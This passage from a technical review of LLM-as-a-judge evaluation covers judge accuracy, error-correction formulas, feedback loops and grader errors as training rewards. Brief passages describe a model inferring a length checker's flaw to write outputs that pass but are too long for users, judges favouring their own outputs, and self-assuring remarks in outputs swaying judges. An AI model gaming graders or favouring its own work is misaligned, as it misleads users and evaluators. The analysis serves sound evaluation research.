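Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* to measure how well judges choose the correct answer without a reference answer, because earlier tests mostly measured agreement with human preferences. According to *RTLC* (2026), a study of judging prompts, one part has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to questions from sources such as MMLU-Pro. Independent checks, not crowd workers, establish which answer is right. Since the same model wrote both answers, style gives the judge few clues.

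A judge must do more than compare surface meaning. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge based on embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a program can measure their similarity. This judge chose correctly 47.5% of the time, which is statistically no different from random guessing.

Scores from November 2026 are much higher but still far from perfect. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests four "decision models", which choose between answers instead of writing a judgment. They scored 81.1–84.6% on the GPT-4o pairs, averaged over both orders, and 73.7–78.3% on 270 pairs by a Claude model. Either the questions in the Claude set are harder or Claude's wrong answers are more convincing.

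Decision models can rival large generative judges on other benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, the top decision model scored 87.5%, compared with 88.5% for Claude Opus with reasoning and 82.7% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Claude Opus and GPT-5.6 were both tested on a sample of 300 items.

These scores don't show whether the judges failed to grade correctly on the questions they couldn't answer. Testing this would require having each judge answer the questions too, then separating its grading results by whether it answered correctly, as Krumdick and colleagues did.

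### What explicit reasoning adds

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models with and without step-by-step reasoning on the first RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses. They showed every pair in both orders. Each cell gives accuracy without reasoning and then with it:

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
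|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64% → 83% | 45% → 47% | 48% → 48% | 52% → 70% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86% → 93% | 47% → 60% | 72% → 72% | 66% → 87% |
| Qwen3 4B | 95% → 96% | 60% → 79% | 84% → 88% | 77% → 96% |

"Chat Hard" contains pairs with subtle differences. Even with reasoning, the smallest model scored slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing on these pairs and on safety. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning matched or beat the 4-billion-parameter model without it on Chat Hard and the reasoning tasks.

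Reasoning raised the largest model's average accuracy by 10.5 points and took about 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and took about eight times as much.

Safety was the exception, where a written rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model to 95%, compared with 88% for reasoning. The rubrics spell out what counts as a proper refusal, and Jayarao and colleagues think this helps because judging safety means applying a policy. Scoring questions similarly spell out what counts as following an instruction, so they may also suit small judges.

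The benefit of reasoning seems to shrink as models get stronger. Apollo Research (2026) tested judges on 2,904 records of AI coding sessions with planted faults, such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. Reasoning substantially improved small and mid-sized judges such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but not the frontier models. In VerIF's comparison, reasoning helped mainly with counting and format, which programs can check anyway.

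### Judging code without running it

A model that judges code has to work out what the code will do. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight older models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The models saw only a description and the function, and the researchers compared the models' verdicts with the results of software tests. The researchers had first removed faulty tests, including some that an empty function passed.

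GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but its kappa was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It passed 72% of the correct Java functions and half of the wrong ones. The smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, barely distinguished correct Java functions from wrong ones, passing 82% of the former and 79% of the latter. Changing the prompt made little difference.

Some of the functions depended on code that the judges couldn't see, which may explain part of the result. A human reviewer would have trouble with those functions too.

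Newer reasoning models do better for their size. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) compares 26 judges on pairs of answers to coding tasks, and reports that a reasoning model as small as Qwen3 8B can beat non-reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters. But the plain Qwen3 8B still wasn't reliable in the TIR-Judge experiment, where it was right on only 61% of this benchmark's pairs. All 26 judges were also unstable when researchers swapped the order of the answers, renamed variables or added misleading comments.

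None of those changes would affect the result of a well-written software test, except perhaps renaming something the test refers to. Where tests exist, running them is better than using a larger judge.

### Cues in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues changed only the prompt around the code. They tried twelve kinds of cue, such as an appeal to authority or a hint that one answer was a refined version. In the worst case for a GPT-based judge, irrelevant text lowered its accuracy on pairs of software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

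Many of the cues pushed the judge towards one answer, which raised accuracy when that answer was right and lowered it, often a lot, when it was wrong. Average accuracy can hide these changes. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time without a cue, 90% when the cue favours the right answer and 68% when it favours the wrong one. If both cases are equally common, its average accuracy with cues is 79%, only one point lower than without them.

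Reasoning partly protects a judge model from being swayed by the order of the answers or by padding. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, when they swapped the order of the answers, the 4-billion-parameter judge gave consistent verdicts in 91% of cases with reasoning and 83% without. When they padded the worse answer with extra words, it was consistent in 83% of cases with reasoning and 74% without, so padding still affected about one verdict in six even with reasoning.

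The output can also contain cues, such as the remark "I have carefully checked every requirement." In ComplexBench and Meeseeks, the judge receives the whole output, including any such remarks. Extracting the relevant text for the judge as well as for the rule checks would remove many of them.

### Frontier judges in 2026

When given detailed criteria, the strongest current models agree fairly well with experts. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares judge models with legal experts who graded research reports against a rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.726 and GPT-5.4 had 0.715. The benchmark uses GPT-5.4 because its errors were more balanced, with about 1.3 false fails for every false pass, while Gemini and Claude had more than three. A report has to pass every rubric item, so a judge that errs mostly in one direction would distort the results more.

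Judges have more room to disagree when they grade open-ended work. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientists' real requests, 61.1% of the strictest judge's scores fell below the acceptable level, compared with 38.8% of the most lenient judge's. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three judges, scored Claude Opus 5, which was competing with it for first place, 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did. In *Legal Research Bench*, by contrast, each judge agreed least with the experts on models from its own developer, and showed no sign of leniency towards them.

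The type of question can matter more than the choice between two strong judges. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) has 1,116 science questions with right-or-wrong verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 graded the same set of responses and passed 504 and 505 respectively, disagreeing on only one. This agreement shows that the judges were consistent with each other, but it doesn't establish that their verdicts were accurate.

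There is less evidence that small current models are capable judges. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), experts agreed with 23 of the 32  verdicts they reviewed (72%) from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on whether an AI's work was at least as good as the work it was compared with. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%. Human graders agree with each other about 65% of the time on related comparisons, so a rate higher than 72% may not be attainable.

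The frontier models of April 2026 also had the gap between raw agreement and kappa that Norman and colleagues found, so a newer model still needs to be checked against human labels on the kind of question it will grade.

### The smallest model shown to work in each role

In this table, a model "works" if its verdicts came close to human or program-checked ones, or if people confirmed the results of a pipeline that used it. Models smaller than those listed may also work.

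| Role | Evidence | Smallest model shown to work | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing extraction functions | Wang and colleagues: part of a pipeline with 98.4% accuracy, but no results for smaller models | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | May 2025 |
| Matching short maths answers to a reference | Chandak and colleagues: π of 0.97 | Qwen3 1.7B | July 2025 |
| Matching short answers in words to a reference | Chandak and colleagues: close to agreement between people | Qwen3 4B | July 2025 |
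| Matching difficult or disputed answers to a reference | Liu and colleagues: 85% accuracy | CompassVerifier 3B, trained for the task | 2025 |
| Grading long finance and maths answers with an expert reference | Krumdick and colleagues: kappa of 0.69–0.73 | Llama 3.3 70B | 2025 |
| Judging simple requirements such as topic, without a reference | Wang and colleagues: part of the same pipeline | Qwen2.5 32B | May 2025 |
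| Choosing the better of two chat responses | Jayarao and colleagues: 96% on ordinary pairs, 79% on hard ones | Qwen3 4B with reasoning | 2025 |
| Choosing the correct one of two difficult answers, without a reference | *To Jev or Not to Jev*: 74–85% for four decision models | None close to error-free | November 2026 |
| Judging code without running it | Crupi and colleagues: the best of eight judges passed half of the wrong Java functions | None of the eight | 2025 |
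| Applying a detailed legal rubric | *Legal Research Bench*: kappa of 0.715 | GPT-5.4 | October 2026 |

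## How grading errors change benchmark scores

A benchmark score combines hundreds or thousands of verdicts. Mistakes in those verdicts can add up, cancel out or favour one model over another, depending on how the score is calculated.

Grading errors most affect scores that require a response to pass every question, such as the utility rate. Suppose each verdict is right 98.4% of the time, the figure Wang and colleagues report for Meeseeks, and errors are independent. The verdicts on a prompt are then all right 93.8% of the time if it has four requirements (0.984⁴) and 85.1% of the time if it has ten.

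Grading errors are unlikely to be independent, because verdicts on the same response often share a cause of error. In the Meeseeks prompt for 80 comments, three rule checks use the same extracted list, so one bad extraction can produce several wrong verdicts. When errors cluster this way, the same number of errors affects fewer prompts, so all the verdicts are right on a larger share of prompts. That share would be 98.4% if errors always occurred together, and 93.6% for four requirements or 84% for ten if no two errors ever fell on the same prompt. Assuming independence therefore gives a share close to the worst case.

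Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a related kind of clustering. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. These numbers don't transfer to Meeseeks, where one judge answers several questions, but they do suggest that errors concentrate on particular items and that adding judges removes few of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern. When three language models graded 84 items on which a decision model had been confidently wrong, 218 of their 252 verdicts repeated its mistake, compared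 with about 121 expected under independence.

False fails also distort the utility rate more than false passes do. A grader might recognise 95% of met requirements and 90% of violated ones, with independent errors. A response that meets all four of its requirements would then pass only if all four verdicts are right, which happens 81% of the time. A response that violates one requirement would pass only if the grader misses that violation and gets the other three right, which happens 9% of the time. If a model's true utility rate is 60% and each of its other responses violates one requirement, it will score about 52%. With ten requirements per prompt, it will score about 38%.

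### The observed pass rate

Scores that count single questions, such as ComplexBench's, behave differently because false passes and false fails partly cancel out. Let *p* be the true pass rate, *s* the share of true passes that the grader recognises, and *c* the share of true fails that it recognises. The observed pass rate *q* has two parts. True passes that the grader recognises contribute s·p, and true fails that it wrongly passes contribute (1 − c)(1 − p). So:

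q = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

The table applies this to the grader above and to the lenient judge from the invented sample of 100 outputs, which was 90% accurate but caught only two of the ten wrong outputs:

| True pass rate | Observed with s = 0.95, c = 0.90 | Observed with s = 0.98, c = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 84% |
| 60% | 61% | 91% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 96% |
| 100% | 95% | 98% |

With the better grader, a true score of 60% appears as 61%, even though 7% of the verdicts are wrong. About 3% of all verdicts are false fails and 4% are false passes, so most of the errors cancel out. An accurate average score is therefore weak evidence that the grader is accurate.

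The bias depends on the evaluated model's true pass rate and, for this grader, is zero at two thirds. Models below that rate score too high because they produce more wrong outputs that the grader can pass by mistake, while models above it score too low because they produce more correct outputs that the grader can fail by mistake.

Rearranging the formula gives the effect on the gap between two models:

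q = (s + c − 1)·p + (1 − c)

Grading errors multiply any true difference between two models' scores by s + c − 1, known as Youden's J. For the better grader, J is 0.85, so the 30-point gap between 60% and 90% appears as 25.5 points. For the lenient judge, J is 0.18, and the same gap appears as about 5 points. The ranking stays the same as long as both models face the same error rates, but sampling noise can easily hide such a small gap.

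### Checking the grader

To use these formulas, a developer needs human labels for a sample of the grader's verdicts. Suppose people check 500 verdicts and confirm 492, or 98.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the grader's accuracy is about 96.9% to 99.2%. If errors are independent, the chance that all four verdicts on a prompt are right is between 88% and 97%. For ten verdicts, the range is 73% to 92%.

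The interval may be wider still. If the 500 verdicts are four on each of only 125 responses, errors that cluster within responses make the sample less informative. With a correlation of 0.4 between errors on the same response, about what Kohli found between judges on the same item, the 500 verdicts carry as much information as about 227 independent ones, and the interval becomes 95.8% to 99.4%.

Overall accuracy also doesn't determine the direction of the bias. Suppose the sample has 350 right outputs and 150 wrong ones. If all eight errors are false passes, *c* is 94.7% and the pass rate is 1.6 points too high. If all eight are false fails, *s* is 97.7% and the pass rate is 1.6 points too low. The estimate of *c* is less certain because it comes from the smaller group. With 142 of the 150 wrong outputs recognised, the interval for *c* runs from 90% to 97%.

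### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for the true pass rate gives:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With the better grader, an observed score of 86.5% becomes (0.865 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 90%. The correction changes only the overall score and can't identify which verdicts were wrong.

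Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and add a confidence interval. They estimate *s* and *c* from a *calibration set*, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have graded. The variance of the corrected score is approximately:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·c(1 − c)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

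Here *n* is the number of outputs that the judge grades for the benchmark, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in the calibration set. The three terms in the brackets come from the benchmark's limited size, the uncertainty about *c* and the uncertainty about *s*. The denominator magnifies all three when the judge is poor.

Suppose the better grader marks 1,000 outputs, and people have labelled 100 wrong and 100 right outputs for calibration. An observed score of 61% would then be corrected to 60%, plus or minus 5.4 points. (Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, which widens the margin slightly.) Grading more outputs could not reduce the margin below 4.1 points, because the calibration set would stay the same size.

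An interval that ignores the judge's errors looks more precise but can miss the true score. For the model with a true score of 90%, it would run from 84.4% to 88.6%. Grading more outputs would narrow the interval around the same wrong value.

The best mix of labels depends on the score. When most outputs are right, errors in *s* matter more, so more of the labels should go to right outputs. For a model with an observed score of 86.5%, Lee and colleagues' rule would assign about 164 of 200 labels to right outputs and 36 to wrong ones. They suggest labeling about ten of each first to get rough error rates.

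Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six older models in Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers. They randomly split the human-labelled comparisons into calibration and test sets 100 times. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge and 10% of the comparisons used for calibration, their intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of the splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to separate most leading models.

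The next table shows how often the six models came out in exactly the right order:

| Judge | Share used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

For GPT-4.1 with the small calibration set, the correction made the ranking worse. The raw scores already gave the right order most of the time, and the noise from uncertainty about *s* and *c* outweighed the bias the correction removed. A developer who cares only about the order of the models may therefore do better with raw scores from a strong judge than with a correction based on few labels.

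Evaluators can also ignore the judge and use the human labels as a small benchmark. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches for the same number of labels, assuming unlimited free verdicts from the judge. If *s* and *c* are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected score to be more precise than the human labels alone, even for a model with a true score of 50%. At 90%, the judge helps only for true scores between about 17% and 83%, and at 95%, between 6% and 94%. In their Chatbot Arena example, none of seven judges was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, another set of paired answers, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

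### When two models swap places

Lee and colleagues' correction allows the pass rate to differ between the calibration set and the benchmark, but it assumes that *s* and *c* stay the same. That assumption can fail when a grader is less accurate on one model's outputs than on another's. For example, an extraction function might often miss the items in model A's lists because A numbers them unusually.

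Suppose A's true pass rate is 80% and B's is 76%. The grader recognises 90% of both models' wrong outputs and 95% of B's right outputs, but only 88% of A's:

| | True pass rate | Observed | Corrected with B's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| Model B | 76% | 74.6% | 76.0% |

B now appears to be ahead by 2.2 points. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on B's outputs widens this false lead to 2.6 points. Correcting A's score with error rates measured on A's own outputs would restore the right order, but would require a second set of labels.

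Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this happens with real judges. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen2.5 7B on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. These are the estimated differences in accuracy, Gemma minus Qwen, with Mistral Large as judge:

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
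| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but it scored almost 13 points behind Qwen on the raw verdicts and 33 points behind after the shared correction. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the order. Correcting with separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was better. This correction divides by the judge's J, which was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by such small numbers greatly magnifies any error.

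*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the score without estimating *s* and *c*. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's pass rate on all of a model's outputs and adds the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate on a labelled sample. If the judge passes 61% of all outputs, and on the sample it passes 62% while people pass 59%, the estimate is 61 − 3 = 58%. The labelled outputs must come from the model being evaluated, so every new model needs new labels. Fiedler used a weighted version that relies less on the judge when its verdicts are uninformative. It got the order right in biology but made the gap far too large. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows when such methods give more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen.

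Fiedler recommends reporting *s*, *c* and J for each evaluated model, with intervals, before relying on a corrected comparison. A large difference in J between models is a clear warning against using the same error rates for them, but a small difference doesn't prove that doing so is safe. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still led to the confident but false conclusion that Gemma performed worse.

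Error rates can also change over time. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs and colleagues describe how a vendor's upgrade to the judge model at MagicSchool lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day. The team had to investigate before it could confirm that the judge had changed and the product had not got worse.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still rank models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the true labels at a rate *r* can bias any one model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only when the true gap between two models is more than 2(1 − r), which is 3.2 points at 98.4% agreement and 24 points at 88%. These are worst cases, and errors are usually more balanced, but leading models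 often differ by less than three points.

They also describe a case in which the whole ranking reverses. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions itself, gets 80 right, and marks a model's answer correct only when it matches its own. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. Each extra right answer disagrees with the judge and lowers the model's score by one point, so A scores 95% and B scores 90%.

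### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge can still reduce the number of human labels needed for an unbiased estimate. The saving depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, ρ. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used on their own. In the notation above:

ρ² = p(1 − p)(s + c − 1)² / [q(1 − q)]

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's outputs. Each human label is then worth at most two, so a judge can save at most half of the labelling. The grader with s = 0.95 and c = 0.90 shows how the saving falls as the evaluated model improves:

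| True pass rate | Share of verdicts that are right | Most that one label is worth | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93.0% | 3.7 | 271 |
| 90% | 94.5% | 2.3 | 443 |
| 95% | 94.8% | 1.7 | 591 |

The proof requires the evaluated model to be right more often than the grader, which is true only in the last row. The grader has hardly changed there, but the same labels are less useful because, when few outputs are wrong, a small number of grading errors hides much of the remaining variation.

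In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using a model as judge cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, the reduction was always less than half. This limit therefore held even for some judges that were better than the models they graded.

The proof covers unbiased estimates that use labels on randomly chosen outputs and a yes-or-no verdict from the judge on each output. Choosing which outputs to label, or using the judge's confidence instead of a yes or no, can help somewhat. A biased estimate could need fewer labels, but it could also rank the models incorrectly.

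The limit's most important assumption for rule-augmented grading is that judging is about as hard as doing the task. Splitting an instruction into small questions is a way to make judging easier. On Meeseeks, the evaluated models' first attempts scored between 65% and 83%, well below the pipeline's reported accuracy of 98.4%. If that figure refers to single verdicts and is the same for passes and fails, each human label used with the judge could be worth about 12 labels used without it, for a model with a true pass rate of 75%. The limit is more relevant when a judge grades difficult answers without a reference, because the judge may then be no better at the questions than the model it grades.

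### When nearly every output is good

If almost all outputs are good, false alarms can account for nearly the whole observed failure rate. MagicSchool's 21 deployed evaluators, each a judge with a rubric for one kind of failure, are an extreme case. Rohlfs and colleagues report the results on 2,482 synthetic prompts, written as risky edge cases and answered by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every evaluator graded every answer, for about 52,000 verdicts:

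| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Share of verdicts that were flags | 7.7% | 0.17% |
| Flags that pointed to a real failure | 24 | 43 |
| Precision per flag | 0.6% | 49% |

The number of real failures found rose even though the number of flags fell by 98%, so the old evaluators evidently missed failures as well as raising false alarms. Some of the increase may come from a difference in the audits, because the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the old flags but read all 88 new ones.

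The old evaluators reported failures in 7.7% of verdicts, but the true rate was around 0.1% if the 43 confirmed failures are most of those present. Almost all the failures on a dashboard based on those flags would have been false alarms by the judges, so it would have shown very little about the product.

The team's three changes worked as follows:

- **Repeated runs.** Most evaluators now need three to five unanimous fail verdicts from the same judge. The first pass ends the process, so a good output usually needs only one run. The system records split verdicts separately.
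- **A judge for each task.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles most questions of tone, writing and teaching, and GPT-5.4 handles most checks of structure and mathematics. One evaluator uses the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5.
- **Softer rubrics.** A failure now often has to be unmistakable or dominate the whole response, and a single item on a checklist is no longer enough. For instance, three phrases of praise in a short passage used to count as sycophancy. The new rubric requires at least five, and the praise must also displace the educational content.

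Repeating the grading without other changes reduced flags much less than it would have if the judge's errors were independent. If a judge wrongly flagged a random 2% of good outputs in each run, all three runs would flag the same good output only 0.0008% of the time. When the team tried three runs on three evaluators without changing the rubrics, flags fell by only about 40%. Most false alarms evidently recurred because the judge applied the rubric the same way each time.

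The rubrics probably account for most of the gain. Rohlfs and colleagues infer this from their records, although they never tested each change separately. The evaluator for shallow answers flagged 55% of cases before the changes and 0.12% after. But a softer rubric also narrows the definition of failure, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

The 49% precision may not hold in live traffic either. The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the results, and designed those cases to be riskier than ordinary messages. If real failures were a tenth as common in live traffic and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would be about 9%.

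To check that evaluators still caught serious failures under the softer rubrics, the team built a second synthetic set of 570 severe cases, with 12 to 79 for each evaluator. In one, a student mentions thoughts of self-harm in an essay, and the AI gives feedback on the essay without responding to the disclosure. Before the changes, the lowest-scoring evaluator caught 73% of its severe cases. After them, every evaluator caught all of its cases.

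The set is useful for rejecting a rubric that has become too lenient. The team discarded one candidate for the student-safety evaluator because it passed a response that ignored a student's distress. The perfect final score is weaker evidence than it looks. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is 73.5% with 12 out of 12 cases caught, and 95.4% with 79 out of 79. The team also dropped any case that people found borderline or on which people and judge models disagreed, so the set excludes the failures that judges are most likely to miss. The team then required the evaluators for the most critical failures to catch every case before deployment.

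The test therefore can't provide the value of *c* for ordinary failures, which the Rogan-Gladen correction would need. Estimating it from randomly chosen passes would require people to read a great many outputs. If they read 3,000 passed outputs for one evaluator and found no failures, the true failure rate among all of that evaluator's passed outputs could still be as high as 0.1%, about the same as the overall failure rate on the benchmark. It would be better to start with the outputs that received split verdicts, because at least one run failed each of them. Reading these can reveal failures that the unanimous rule missed, but not those that the judge passed on every run.

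## Grades used as feedback and as training rewards

In a one-round benchmark, a wrong verdict changes only the score. If the evaluated model receives the verdict and tries again, the error also affects its next response. If developers train a model on the verdicts, the error can change how that model answers every later prompt.

### The Meeseeks loop

After each round, Meeseeks sends the evaluated model a list of the requirements it failed, with reasons such as a comment's measured length, and prompts it for a corrected response.

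The 2025 preprint by Wang and colleagues allowed three rounds. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, raised its utility rate from 58.3% in the first round to 78.1% in the third, and GPT-4o went from 31.2% to 53.1%. Both gained about 20 percentage points, but o3-mini eliminated nearly half of its first-round failures, while GPT-4o eliminated about a third. Both models are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

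Some of this gain may come from having another attempt, whatever the feedback contains. *RefineBench*, a set of 1,002 problems with checklists, helps to separate the two effects by testing models with and without feedback on specific failures. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the feedback and gave models up to ten attempts at questions with known answers. Explaining mistakes evidently helps, at least in maths. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% when a stronger model explained each mistake, which was 26.7 points, or eight problems, more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

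The version of Meeseeks published in July 2026 allows 20 rounds, and Wang and colleagues report that nearly all models still fall short of the ideal after the last one. *Meeseeks-Multilingual* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which followed later in the year, separates general requirements, such as word counts, from regional ones, such as the use of Japanese kana. No model met all the requirements consistently, even with feedback. The overall ranking of models settled by the fifth round, so a developer who wants only that ranking can stop there and save most of the cost. Regional rankings took longer to settle.

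This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' results, in which models typically improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then more slowly. But a stable ranking can still be wrong. If the grader repeatedly fails one model's correct responses because of their layout, that model will stay ranked too low no matter how many rounds it gets.

### When the feedback is wrong

A false fail in the feedback loop leads the model to "fix" something that was already correct. Wrong feedback can also teach the model to satisfy the grader instead of the user. For example, Meituan's length checker counts words instead of characters. A capable model might infer this from the feedback and write seven-word comments, which would pass but be far too long for the user.

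Dependencies between requirements can multiply such errors. If the judge wrongly marks the 80 comments as not about takeaway coupons, all four requirements fail, and the model may rewrite 80 good comments.

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), give a condition for when another round helps. They studied models that correct themselves, but the arithmetic is the same with an outside grader. Let ECR be the share of wrong answers that a round corrects and EIR the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy over one round is

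ECR × (1 − Acc) − EIR × Acc

which is positive only if ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc). Suppose a model corrects 40% of its unmet requirements in each round and spoils 3% of those it had met. At 90% accuracy, another round gains 1.3 points. At 95%, it loses about 0.9 points, because there is less to correct and more to spoil. Accuracy would settle at 0.40/0.43, or 93%. If false fails raised the share of spoiled requirements to 5%, it would settle at 89%.

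Even a model that never spoils anything can't pass a requirement that the grader wrongly fails in every round. With four requirements and a persistent 1% false-fail rate on each, a perfect model would have a utility rate of 0.99⁴, or about 96%. With ten requirements, the rate would be about 90%.

Errors that vary from one response to the next have a different effect. If a prompt counts as solved once any response passes, a perfect model will soon get past a random false fail. But a model that always violates a requirement also gets a new chance of a false pass in each round. The table compares these cases, assuming that varying errors are independent between rounds:

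| Rounds allowed | Perfect model, persistent 1% false fails | Perfect model, varying 1% false fails | Model that always violates one requirement, varying 5% false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 5% |
| 3 | 96% | over 99.9% | 14% |
| 20 | 96% | nearly 100% | 64% |

(The last column assumes the other verdicts are right.) Extending a benchmark from 3 rounds to 20 can therefore make a lenient grader much more harmful. A developer could reduce the problem by grading each passing response again with a different extractor or judge.

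### How much of the shortfall comes from the grader

After three rounds, o3-mini still failed 21.9% of prompts. The reported grading accuracy was 98.4%, so with four requirements per prompt, grading errors could affect at most 6.4% of responses, or 1.6% if accuracy was measured per response. Even if every grading error marked a correct response as failed, most of the failures would be real.

This limit holds only if the human checkers' sample represents responses from the last round, and it may not. Models repair some of their real failures in each round, but persistent false fails remain. Suppose 400 of 1,000 prompts fail in the first round, 40 of them falsely, and each later round repairs 40% of the real failures. By the third round, about 130 real failures and the same 40 false ones remain, so the false share of failures has risen from 10% to 24%. By the tenth round it would be over 90%.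 Real models wouldn't repair such a steady share, because the hardest failures remain, but false fails should still be most concentrated in the later rounds.

The best check is to have people read the responses that still fail in the last round and decide whether the model or the grader is at fault. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for the 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues say their annotators mainly did basic data validation, such as looking for logical errors, which is a different task.

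Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to sort the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had still not solved after ten attempts into three groups: the model had failed to use good feedback, the feedback was faulty, or something else had gone wrong, such as an ambiguous question. o4-mini agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample. Failure to use good feedback was the most common cause on all four datasets shown, accounting for 63–100% of the unsolved questions. But faulty feedback accounted for 25–31% on two of them, MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, even though the model writing the feedback had the correct answers.

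Those percentages show that a plateau can have both causes at once, but they don't apply to Meeseeks, where most of the feedback comes from rule checks.

A second check would measure the ceiling directly. People could write or confirm a fully correct response to each of a few hundred prompts, then run those responses through the grader. If 6% failed, a perfect model that wrote similar responses would score about 94%. This test would miss false fails caused by layouts the writers didn't think of, so it complements reading the failures.

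In the 2025 study, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was both the judge and an evaluated model, so it graded some of its own responses. This may have biased its grades, but that has not been tested. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favour their own outputs or those of models in the same family, even when a program can check the answer to every question. The bias was much smaller than in pairwise comparisons, and using several judges reduced it without removing it.

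In Meeseeks, rule checks limit how many verdicts such a bias could affect, and Qwen's low utility rate doesn't suggest a large advantage. But a model may also misread a requirement the same way when it writes and when it judges, in which case it would pass its own mistake and never receive feedback on it. Regrading responses from Qwen and a few other models with a judge from another family would show whether Qwen's score falls more than the others' scores. The same check would be useful to anyone who follows the suggestion in Meituan's guide that one model can fill all three roles, because that model would both write the extraction functions for its own responses and judge them.

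### Random errors and errors that a model can learn to trigger

In training, the grade becomes a reward, and the usual algorithm compares it with the average reward for several responses to the same prompt. With the earlier notation, where *s* is the share of right outputs that the grader recognises and *c* the share of wrong ones, a right response earns an average reward of *s* and a wrong one earns 1 − *c*. The difference is

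s − (1 − c) = s + c − 1 = J

so the same J that shrinks the gap between two models' scores also weakens the training signal. If J is 0, right and wrong responses earn the same on average and the model learns nothing useful. If J is negative, training makes it worse.

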